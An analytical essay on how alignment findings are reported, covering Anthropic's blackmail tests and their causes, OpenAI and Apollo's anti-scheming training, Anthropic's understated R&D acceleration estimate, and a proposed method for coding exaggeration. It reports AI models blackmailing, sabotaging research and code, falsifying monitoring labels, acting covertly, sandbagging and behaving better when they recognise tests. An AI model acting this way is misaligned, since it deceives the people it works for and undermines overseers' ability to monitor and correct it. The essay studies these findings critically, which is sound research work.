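| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, with reasoning about values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

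The first result surprised the team because the rate barely fell, even though every example showed an AI resisting a temptation much like those in the test. Examples in which the AI also explained its values worked far better. The advice data worked as well as the largest set of examples with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user faced the dilemma in those conversations and the AI only gave advice.

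The figure for advice is not entirely clear. Kutasov and colleagues write in their introduction that this training reduced misalignment "to zero". Later, they report that the rate rose to 19% when they left out one step in preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave). They call that a 19-fold difference, which implies a rate of about 1% with the step included. The public post refers only to "the same improvement", soon after giving the 3% figure. Readers could come away with zero, 1% or 3%. These differences are small, but as in many medical papers, the strongest claim is in the part that most people read.

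The team also gave pretrained models further training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the training material was unrelated to blackmail. The starting rate is higher than in the table because this experiment used a different experimental model and measured only blackmail.

This is good evidence that the training works, at least on Anthropic's own tests. The researchers changed the training data themselves and compared the resulting models, so they avoid the problem medical researchers have when they only observe patients. The advice training also improved results on a broader automated assessment that included situations unlike the honeypots.

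The evidence from Anthropic's released models is weaker. According to the public post, every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, compared with blackmail rates of up to 96% for Opus 4. But Anthropic changed many things between those models. It had also trained Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios similar to the test, which partly explains their scores. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

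The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic "has now eliminated the behaviour" from the models it releases. That goes further than the technical post, in which Kutasov and colleagues describe Opus 4.5's 0% score as a result on their current tests and "not a guarantee of safety". Even within one scenario, a model that never blackmailed anyone in 100 runs could have a true blackmail rate as high as about 3%.

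### Which experiments bear on the cause

Finding a remedy does not by itself reveal what caused the problem. Paracetamol lowers a fever whichever infection is behind it. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded it.
2. Some other part of post-training, such as training for capabilities, had a bad side effect.
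3. The safety training had gaps, so in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They now think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tool use, but in the blackmail test it acted on its own through an email account.

| Experiment | Result | Bearing on the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A smaller version of post-training, focused on alignment data | Misalignment fell slightly, then levelled off | This training probably did not create the behaviour, but did little to remove it |
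| A different name for the AI in a test of research sabotage | Sabotage became more common | The safety training was partly tied to the character called Claude |
| Stories about well-behaved AIs, added before post-training | Misalignment fell | Text about AIs can affect behaviour in these tests |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | Misalignment fell from 22% to about 1% | Very little |

The first experiment is reasonable evidence against accidental rewards in the safety training, but much weaker evidence against the second explanation. Kutasov and colleagues report that models improved further during reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards good responses, and they count this against the first two explanations. But they used only exercises aimed at harmlessness. If training on difficult coding tasks, for example, had made Claude more ruthless about reaching its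 goals, this experiment would probably not have shown it.

The other two results about the cause support the idea that pretraining matters. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude treats the test as the start of a dramatic story and acts as it expects an AI in such a story to act. They write that it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction.

That is plausible, but none of the experiments isolates the effect of science fiction. Pretraining text also includes many stories of people who blackmail each other. The experiment with positive stories is partial evidence for the fiction explanation, which would look much less likely if those stories had made no difference. To test it properly, the researchers would have had to remove stories about evil AI from the pretraining text, or add more, and see whether the blackmail rate changed. Comparing the positive stories with stories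 about well-behaved people would also have helped show whether it matters that the characters are AIs.

CBS News had offered another kind of explanation in November 2025. Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, and his team study activity inside Claude. When the model recognised that a shutdown was coming, they noticed patterns that they identified as panic. This is compatible with any of the three explanations, because it concerns what happened during the test, not which training led to it. It is unclear whether the patterns caused the blackmail or merely accompanied it, and the story does not mention any attempt to suppress them and see what Claude did. "Panic" has the same problem as "incoherent" in the "Hot Mess" study, since viewers will give it its everyday meaning.

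### From the technical post to the thread

Each of Anthropic's three accounts put the cause differently:

| Text | Where the behaviour came from |
| --- | --- |
| Technical post | Gaps in safety training let Claude fall back on pretraining, where it "most likely" learned how AIs behave from science fiction |
| Public post | The pretrained model was largely responsible, and post-training failed to discourage the behaviour enough |
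| Thread | The company believed that the "original source" was "internet text that portrays AI as evil" and interested in self-preservation |

The thread's explanation also appears in the technical post, and it is hedged in both, since "we believe" is about as cautious as "most likely". But in the technical post it is a guess within a long discussion of the evidence, while in the thread it became the answer to why Claude chose blackmail. How large the exaggeration looks again depends on which document the thread is compared with. The public post does not mention stories about evil AI as a cause, so anyone who compared the thread with that post alone would find a new causal claim.

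The emphasis also moved away from Anthropic's own part in the problem. Kutasov and colleagues name gaps in the company's safety training as the main explanation. In the thread, Anthropic wrote that its post-training "wasn't making it worse" but "also wasn't making it better". This is consistent with the technical post, but the wording makes the problem sound more like bad luck than an omission.

Vermes based her story for the technology site Futurism, *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, on those sentences. She quoted them accurately, including the hedge, but widened "internet text" to everything people have written about rogue AI, from news reports to social media posts. The line under the headline was "Anthropic would rather blame the internet than its poor training". That is an understandable reaction to the thread, but it is wrong as a description of the research,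 because both posts state that Anthropic needed to improve its safety training.

Vermes also wrote that Claude Opus 4 had ended up "blackmailing a human user" during testing, but the supposed user was a character in some emails. Most of the earlier coverage had mentioned the artificial setting of the 2025 result, but this story largely left it out.

IFLScience was more careful about the cause and presented part of the explanation as something the team "hypothesized". But it misreported an experiment, saying that Claude was "a bit more likely" to attempt blackmail under another name. Kutasov and colleagues showed this effect for research sabotage and described the increase as significant. IFLScience therefore understated the effect and linked it to the behaviour readers had already heard of.

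### The dispute over fiction as the cause

Simon Lermen criticised the thread on LessWrong in *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*. Hyperstition is the idea that writing about something helps to bring it about, and Lermen used the word for the claim that text about misaligned AI makes AI misaligned. (Anthropic did not use the word, as a commenter pointed out, and Lermen changed his post to make that clear.)

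His main objection was that the cited research is mostly about something else. The most effective training had Claude reason through users' ethical dilemmas, and it worked better than stories about good AIs. Lermen accepted that pretraining affects behaviour and that models probably do play roles learned from it. He objected to the narrower claim that text about evil, self-preserving AI was the source, and offered two alternatives that would fit the same results:

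- Claude had read many stories about people blackmailing each other, and took the part of the disgruntled employee because the emails contained such obvious cues.
- Reinforcement learning had given Claude a weak drive to seek power, and it saw blackmail as a way to get some.

In either case, he argued, a large dose of positive stories could have overwhelmed the original tendency. The experiment would look the same.

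One commenter asked whether Lermen had read the research, which has a section on why the behaviour happens. The commenter argued that the stories were evidence about the cause even though they were not the best remedy, because pretraining could have produced the blackmail while something in post-training was the most effective way to stop it. They conceded that the research does not show that stories about misaligned AI were definitely the cause, and suspected that role-playing and the contrived scenario also had large effects.

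The commenter is right that the technical post discusses causes and contains relevant experiments, which support the view that pretraining was a large part of the problem. Lermen is right that these experiments hardly test the more specific claim in the thread. His alternative explanation about human blackmail stories also fits Kutasov and colleagues' conclusion, because it places the source in pretraining. His other alternative is essentially their second explanation, which they rejected on thin evidence.

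Lermen had exaggerated too. He first wrote that the research did not seem related to hyperstition at all, but after a comment he called this "overclaiming" and changed it to "only vaguely related". In reply to the objection about causes, he accepted that the results are "in some sense" evidence for the fiction theory, because they are compatible with it, but he thought them too weak to justify Anthropic's stated belief. RobertM had made a similar correction in the argument over the "Hot Mess" study, and in both cases the forum's readers caught the critic's overstatement as well as the company's.

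According to Lermen, many large accounts shared the sentence about internet text, and most of them read it as proof that writing about misaligned AI is the root of misalignment. He thought this idea was convenient for an AI company because it shifts responsibility to people who warn about AI, though he acknowledged that Anthropic had never explicitly blamed them. He later agreed with another commenter that the reaction on X was worse than Anthropic's wording warranted. So the claim probably grew stronger at least twice, first when the company presented a guess as the main explanation, and then when readers dropped the "we believe".

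### Whether the remedy carries over to other situations

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This seems at first to contradict the most striking part of the May result, that advice about users' dilemmas changed what Claude did in its own dilemmas.

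The two are compatible, because "often" allows exceptions and Kutasov and colleagues had also reported failures. Training on scenarios close to the test improved scores on that test but not on the broader assessment. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude believes or what "you" believe, which they took as a sign that the model had not fully adopted the Claude character. They claimed that some kinds of training carry over better than others, and they had tested this mainly on smaller models and a limited set of situations. Lindsey's remark does count against the reading that Anthropic has found a general solution, but Kutasov and colleagues had themselves called the methods insufficient for ensuring alignment.

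Blackmail is only one way a model can act against the people it works for. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in July 2026, presents four case studies of leading models from several developers. The models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI and coached whistleblowers.

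## When do announcements state their limits, or understate a finding?

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, announced an alignment result from training two models against covert misbehaviour. They put the most quotable number right beside the main caveat, that the models might be behaving better partly because they recognised the tests. News stories generally kept that caveat, and one exaggerated it. Companies can also understate a finding, as Anthropic did in a 2026 report on risks from its models.

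### The training and the tests

The researchers behind OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) counted covert actions because scheming is hard to measure directly. A covert action means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The researchers trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short list of principles before acting, such as taking no covert actions and reporting any breach.

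They then ran 26 evaluations in which covert behaviour would help a model reach a goal, though nobody told it to behave that way. The evaluations differed from the training tasks. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) also gives the share of samples in which the models' written reasoning mentioned being tested:

| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Mentions of being tested before | Mentions of being tested after |
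| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

OpenAI described this as a roughly 30-fold reduction in covert actions. In a separate set of conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautioned that the two measures are not directly comparable and said it did not fully understand why the second reduction was smaller.

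The improvement mostly lasted when the researchers gave o4-mini further training in skills such as coding, which raised its rate of covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%. They also tried the method on a version of o4-mini they had trained to sabotage its successor. The method largely suppressed that goal, but with more probing they still found cases where the model pursued it.

### How much recognising a test could explain

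The researchers edited o3's written reasoning to find out whether recognising a test affects its behaviour. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested and less common when they inserted such thoughts. This is good evidence that recognition reduces covert actions in these tests, but it does not show how much of the 30-fold fall is due to recognition.

The rates in the table limit how much of the drop in covert actions could be explained by the models' mentions of being tested. After training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5% of samples, while its rate of covert actions had fallen by 12.6 percentage points. Even if every mention had prevented a covert action, the mentions would explain only 4.5 of those points. For o4-mini, they could explain at most 5.5 of 8.4 points. The real contribution is probably much smaller, because the models would have behaved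 honestly in most of those samples anyway. If mentions were equally common in all kinds of samples, they would explain less than one point for either model.

A model might also recognise a test without writing that it has done so, and this calculation cannot rule that out. The smaller improvement in realistic conversations makes this possibility worth taking seriously, although those conversations also involved a different kind of deception.

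### What the news stories kept

Two news stories show how the press treated the caveats: The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* and Tangermann's *OpenAI Tries to Train AI Not to Deceive Users*, written for the technology site Futurism.

| Text | Size of the fall | Some covert actions remained | Models may recognise tests | Smaller fall in realistic conversations |
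| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Exact rates | In the next sentence | In the next sentence | Further down |
| Apollo Research | Exact rates | Just below the rates | In the opening paragraph | No |
| The Decoder | Exact rates | In the same sentence | In the next key point | No |
| Tangermann | "Roughly 30-fold" | In the same sentence | Yes, but misreported | No |

Neither story gave the headline number without the caveat about tests. Both left out the result for realistic conversations, though other coverage included it.

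The caveat became stronger with each restatement. Apollo Research first wrote that the models' recognition of tests "could" partly explain the lower rates, then wrote in its conclusion that the reduction "appears to be partially driven" by this recognition. The Decoder reported that the improvement may be due "less to genuine safety alignment" and more to the models adapting to tests. It also said the models "frequently" recognised tests, although they mentioned being tested in at most 5.5% of samples. Apollo Research had written that the models often guessed a test's purpose wrongly.

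Tangermann turned the possible problem into the main finding. He wrote in his headline that OpenAI had realised it was teaching AI to deceive users "While Covering Its Tracks", and in his first sentence that the researchers' efforts had "backfired". He supported this by quoting OpenAI's statement that teaching a model to scheme more covertly is "a major failure mode" of attempts to train scheming out. OpenAI was describing a general risk, and then explained how its method was meant to avoid it. Neither organisation reported that the training had made the models more deceptive.

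The researchers acknowledged that a model that has stopped scheming can look the same as one that has learned to hide it. Tangermann's version could therefore be true, but it is not what the study found. His story would score fairly well on a count of caveats because it includes several, even though its headline is the least accurate part of the coverage.

Datamation's headline, *AI Models Can Now Scheme against Creators, OpenAI Study Reveals* (2025), emphasised the danger, while Crouse's, *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research* (2025), emphasised the remedy. Lacsina used an alarming headline, *AI that lies?*, but reported in a caption that OpenAI had seen no widespread harmful scheming in products such as ChatGPT. Quartz reported the problem with the tests as well as OpenAI's statement that there was no evidence today's models could suddenly begin harmful scheming.

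The media soon covered that problem separately. Two days after the announcement, the podcaster Rob Wiblin interviewed Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, who feared that models were getting better at spotting tests faster than researchers were improving the tests. In October, Fortune (2025) covered the same doubt about the low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Apollo had also tested.

### Anthropic's account of its own acceleration

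The case of understatement comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered how much the company's models were speeding up its research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company wrote that AI had made the work significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than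 two".

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate of 1.97, but it left out how close that was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Both "at least 1.5" and "less than 2" are true of 1.97, but they give quite different impressions.

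In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven research. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

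In a risk report, a low estimate of what a product can do is reassuring, whereas elsewhere it usually sounds modest. Leaving out the uncertainty therefore made the situation look more favourable than Anthropic's own figures did. That counts as spin, though there is no evidence that the company meant to mislead anyone.

### What METR saw and what Anthropic redacted

METR published its review alongside a broader study of Anthropic's progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Brinsa adds that METR did not try the unreleased models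 itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

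These results do not by themselves show that Anthropic's August statement was wrong. METR compared October's pace with that of an earlier period, whereas Anthropic compared research using AI with research without it. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times that of the earlier period. AI's total effect would be larger, because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI during that period. The best evidence of understatement is therefore the difference between the public and private reports.

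METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

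Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to protect commercially sensitive details.

The redactions seem to have resulted from the deeper access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report and had no redactions, but it relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Outside review may also lead a company to correct what it has published. After an earlier review of the February risk report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version.

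### The argument against underclaiming

In a 2021 paper later published as *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, warned that language-technology researchers had reacted to hype by exaggerating what their systems could not do. For example, a 2017 experiment showed that reading-comprehension models often failed when someone added a distracting sentence to a passage. Researchers kept citing this result as if it described current systems, even after newer models had become much better at the task.

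Bowman expected two kinds of harm from understating what current systems can do. People who find that a system works may stop trusting the researchers who deny it, including when those researchers warn about real problems such as bias. Understatement also leaves everyone less prepared for more powerful systems. Both harms are plausible, but his paper was mainly an argument and measured neither.

Later evidence, including Gringras and Salahshoor's count of sweeping conclusions about "AI", suggests that the habit Bowman described is still common. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Given those predictions, "not yet by a factor of 2" would have done little to correct expectations.

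The case for caution is still fairly strong. Researchers and companies usually gain more from bold claims than from modest ones, so they could use a warning against understating results as an excuse to exaggerate. If OpenAI had overstated its 30-fold reduction, developers might have released a model with too few other safeguards. Understating it would probably have done less harm, since they would have kept looking for better methods.

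But this reasoning supports low estimates only when the result is good news about safety. When the result is evidence of danger, a low estimate can delay precautions. Someone who wanted to claim no more than the data showed might have preferred Anthropic's public wording, while someone worried about fast AI progress would have wanted to know that the figure could be above two. METR gave an estimate with a wide range, which serves both readers. This also fits Bowman's argument, because he was asking for accuracy, not bolder claims.

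Corrections can also go too far. Mowshowitz treats METR's range of 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval, although METR described it only as a set of values that would not be surprising. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which carries an Associated Press story, summarises the finding by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI "around twice as quickly" as a year ago. It omits the uncertainty and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

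### Where a caveat has to stand

The caveats that news coverage repeated most reliably, such as the warning about tests, appeared beside the main number or at the top of the announcement. METR opened with its notice about redactions, and Bot Mutiny and Brinsa mentioned the redactions in their headlines. OpenAI's result for realistic conversations came much further down, and The Decoder and Tangermann left it out.

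However, these prominent caveats were also interesting in themselves. A model that recognises a test makes a good story, and so does a company that withholds evidence. The qualifier "on well-specified tasks" is less interesting, and the Associated Press summary dropped it even though it was part of METR's central estimate. All six stories examined earlier mentioned the artificial setting of Claude's blackmail, but it would have been hard to describe the blackmail without it.

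A few cases cannot separate the effect of a caveat's position from the effect of its news value, because nobody varied one while holding the other constant. The journalists may also have been unusually careful, since The Decoder specialises in AI and lists the paper itself as its source. The best evidence that a plain caveat can reach the news is still the trial of health press releases, in which some stories repeated the releases' statements about causality.

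Putting the limit in the same sentence as the number takes only a few words. OpenAI could have written that covert actions "fell from 13% to 0.4% in tests that the model sometimes recognised". A journalist who copied the sentence would also copy the caveat, unless an editor cut the last few words.

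## How could exaggeration of alignment results be measured?

Nobody seems to have measured exaggeration of alignment results yet. Searches of preprints and the web in December 2026 found no study that compares a systematic sample of AI safety papers with their announcements, threads and news coverage. The searches did not cover news archives or medical databases. A study modelled on the medical studies looks feasible, but it would need different coding categories and probably a few hundred announcements.

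The closest thing to a measurement is a critique by Summerfield and colleagues (2025). *Lessons from a Chimp* reviews experiments on scheming and argues that researchers often exaggerate when they interpret them. One example is the claim in GPT-4's system card that the model tried to hire and deceive a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to get past a test that screens out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues picked their examples to support an argument, so the paper doesn't measure how common exaggeration is.

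Most research on AI in the news is about questions other than exaggeration, such as whom journalists quote. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes Canadian work that found few critical voices. That finding doesn't show whether a story matches the experiment behind it.

### Two studies to borrow from

Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, paired 800 findings from papers with sentences from news stories or tweets that reported them. Annotators judged causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism. In the computer science pairs, the report turned a correlation (or an explicit statement that there was no link) into a causal claim 18.5% of the time and sounded more certain than the paper 43.5% of the time. It was more general than the paper in 42.9% of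 pairs and less general in 30.4%, so a study that counted only overstatement would have missed many of the distortions.

These rates are probably too high for reporting as a whole, because the team left out pairs in which the two sentences were almost identical. Some of the changes may also be noise. Agreement between annotators was low, with an average kappa of only about 0.2 for causality, certainty and generality, so two sentences with the same meaning will sometimes get different labels.

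Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, compared how five channels describe health uses of language models. They collected 62,783 items from December 2022 to December 2024 by keyword and used GPT-4o mini to discard irrelevant ones, leaving 21,773 news stories, press releases, Reddit posts, and YouTube and TikTok videos. They applied the same measures to every channel, and people checked samples of 100 items for most of the automated steps.

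One measure captures how human a text makes a model sound. The software hides the model's name in a sentence and asks a language model which pronouns would fit the gap:

Score = log(probability of a human pronoun / probability of a non-human pronoun)

A score of 0, for instance, means that "she" and "it" are equally likely. Scores were mostly below 0 in every channel, with the widest spread on TikTok and Reddit. Such a measure could flag words like "wants" or "panics" in alignment coverage, but someone would still have to judge whether the experiment justified them.

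Zhou and colleagues also found that 78.9% of news stories mentioned risks to the quality of information, such as invented facts, compared with 56.8% of press releases. Because the stories and releases were not about the same research, this difference does not show that journalists add warnings that press offices leave out. An alignment study should keep the common measures and human checks, but follow each result through every channel that reports it.

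### Choosing and saving the announcements

The "Hot Mess" blog post and the blackmail tests are well documented because people argued about them. A sample of such cases would probably make exaggeration look more common than it is. Sumner and colleagues avoided this bias by taking a full year of relevant press releases from one group of universities, including those that no newspaper covered. For alignment, the equivalent sample would be every result that a fixed list of companies and institutes announced in a fixed period.

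The researchers would need to publish the list and a definition of an announcement before collecting anything. The codebook in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) has usable rules. It classes a company page as a press release if its main function is to announce a result, and as a research paper only if it presents methods, experiments or findings. Having "/research/" in the web address does not make a page a research paper. Short social media posts, even official ones, are a separate category.

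If there are too many announcements to code, the researchers could take a random sample from each branch of the field. Navaie has registered a plan of this kind for at least 30 papers, divided among training from human feedback, safety testing, interpretability and robustness. But a sample of papers would miss results that exist only as a blog post or thread, and Summerfield and colleagues say much of the research on AI scheming appears that way.

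Researchers have to start saving material on the day of release because it may later change or become unavailable. Part of the original wording of the "Hot Mess" post is available only because a critic quoted it. Zhou and colleagues lost 158 videos to privacy restrictions, and a fault in TikTok's data service cut off their collection from 18 August 2024. An automated archive could save each paper, post, thread and headline daily for the first month and less often after that.

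### How the problem differs from medicine

An AI company often owns the model it writes about, whereas a university press office seldom owns the drug. The company has a commercial interest in the result and controls the prompts, transcripts and access that outsiders would need to check it. The study should therefore record whether the model belongs to the organization reporting the result, a competitor or neither. It could then test whether companies describe failures more mildly when the model is their own.

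There may also be no peer-reviewed paper. In July 2025, none of the scheming papers that Summerfield and colleagues reviewed appeared to have passed formal peer review. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 safety papers from machine-learning, language-technology and ethics venues. Only 28 dealt with scheming and deception, control of models, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, compared with 398 on alignment training. Peer-reviewed papers are therefore scarce mainly on the subjects that make the most alarming headlines.

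The best baseline is therefore the reported results: the counts, prompts and experimental conditions. Abstracts are a poor substitute because, as Thelwall found, they can make stronger claims than the rest of a paper. Separately comparing claims with the paper's wording would keep the study comparable with the British ones. If a company has withheld the results, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence, coders should mark the claim as uncheckable rather than accurate.

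A peer-reviewed baseline can have several versions. The paper on insecure code came out as a preprint, then at the ICML conference in 2025, then in *Nature*. Coders should compare each story with the version that was public when the journalist wrote it. They should score announcements as first published and treat later edits as a separate outcome, since most people may have read an announcement before it was edited.

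Companies also publish several accounts of the same finding at once, as Anthropic did when it explained Claude's blackmail. A journalist can take a caveat from one account and the main claim from another, so coders need all of them.

### Six features to code

The medical scales cover causal wording, advice and claims about people from animal research. Alignment claims need codes for six features:

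| Feature | What the coder records | Example of overstatement | Example of understatement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models tested | Names, versions and settings | "AI" for one model | "One model" when nine of ten did it |
| Setting | Test or real use, instructions given, options available | A scripted test told as a real event | "Only in a contrived test" when it also happened in real use |
| Rate | Number of runs, share and method of scoring | "Models do this" for 4% | "A rare glitch" for 40% |
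| Causal claim | What the researchers varied | "Because" when they varied nothing | "Linked to" after a controlled experiment |
| Key terms | The paper's definition and the everyday meaning | "Lied" for a factual error | "Error" for a planned falsehood |
| Future systems | Any prediction, and the trend behind it | A forecast from a single model | "No bearing on later models" despite a steady trend |

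Papers often omit details about the tested models that coders would need. Gringras and Salahshoor found that among papers that tested models capable of extended reasoning, only 21.2% disclosed in the full text whether that mode was on, and 2.2% did so in the abstract. Overgeneralisation is also common in neighbouring fields. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026), 41% of the coded papers made at least one claim more general than their evidence justified.

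The most important detail of the setting is what the model was instructed to do. Summerfield and colleagues describe a well-known paper on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in which researchers had told the model to give wrong answers. A news story that left this out would make the model's obedience look like sabotage.

Misalignment rates depend on how the answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, rescored the same model outputs with different automatic judges and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. Without a harmless control like this one, a low misalignment rate may be weak evidence that the training or situation being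 studied caused it.

The same paper offers a way to classify causal claims by distinguishing evidence about what a model does, what effects that behavior has, and why the behavior occurs. Gupta and colleagues argue that claims about a model's intentions need the third kind of evidence, which requires researchers to intervene and rule out other explanations.

Key terms are the hardest to code, as the argument over "incoherence" showed. Summerfield and colleagues cite another example, a report that models "hack" when losing at chess. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but the researchers' definition of hacking also covered unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones. Coders would need the paper's definition in front of them when coding each text.

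Nobody has tested future systems, so coders cannot compare predictions about them with a result. They can only check whether the study found a trend across models and whether the prediction follows that trend.

### An invented result, coded at each stage

Suppose researchers test one model, Model M, in one scripted setting, as a customer-service assistant whose instructions limit refunds. In 12 of 300 runs (4%), the model tells a customer that a lost parcel is on its way. The researchers do not remove the refund limit for comparison or check whether the model had opened the tracking record.

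In the table, + means stronger or broader than the results support, and 0 means matched.

| Text | Wording | Models | Setting | Rate | Cause | Terms | Future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract | "In a scripted test, Model M deceived customers in 4% of runs" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | 0 |
| Announcement | "In a scripted test, pressure to limit refunds led Model M to deceive a few customers" | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | + | 0 |
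| Thread | "Pressure to limit refunds led Model M to deceive customers. Stronger models will do it more" | 0 | + | + | + | + | + |
| News headline | "AI deceives its users" | + | + | + | 0 | + | 0 |
| News story, opening | "Model M wrongly told customers that lost parcels were on their way in 4% of runs of a scripted test" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Deceived" gets a + because the model may just have made a mistake. The announcement's causal claim also gets a + because the researchers never varied the refund limit.

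The headline overstates four features, but the journalist introduced only one of them, by changing "Model M" to "AI". The abstract introduced the loaded verb, and the researchers' thread omitted the setting and the rate. The headline also leaves out the thread's causal claim and forecast, so it is more cautious than the thread in those two respects. To assign responsibility, coders would also need evidence of what the journalist had read, such as copied quotes or links.

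Adding up the scores would hide most of this. If the company called the 12 runs "an isolated glitch", it would understate the rate, for a score of −1. If it also wrote "AI" instead of "Model M", that would add +1, and the total would be zero despite two errors. The study should report overstatement and understatement separately for each feature. Bowman's argument that understating results also misleads people is a good reason to count both.

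A missing rate needs its own rule, because leaving it out can exaggerate a finding or play it down. Coders could count the omission as overstatement when the rate is below half and as understatement when it is above half. This cutoff is arbitrary, but they could apply it consistently.

Coders should also note whether each change makes AI look safer or more dangerous, since a stronger claim can do either.

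### Coders who do not know the source

A coder who expects newspapers to exaggerate may find more exaggeration in them. The researchers could reduce this bias by removing names, logos and formatting, replacing "Claude" with "Model A" and shuffling the texts. Wührl and colleagues hid the source in their task on sensational language. Style would still give some texts away, and anyone who follows AI would recognise the blackmail test. Coders should therefore guess the source of each text, because frequent correct guesses would mean the blinding had failed.

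Coders should also work on one feature at a time. Wührl and colleagues first had annotators label four features together, and agreement was very low. It was still low when they labelled the features separately, perhaps because each annotator saw only about a dozen items. Sumner and colleagues' coders used a detailed protocol and agreed much more closely, which suggests that training helps, although their categories were also easier to apply.

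Language models could do the initial scoring, much as James and colleagues used them to score papers. But having Claude judge Anthropic's announcements would create a conflict of interest, and the choice of judge can considerably change the measured rate of exaggeration.

### How many stories the study would need

Suppose the study asks whether news stories exaggerate more often after an exaggerated announcement than after an accurate one, and the true rates are 30% and 15%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of independent stories needed in each group is:

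n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

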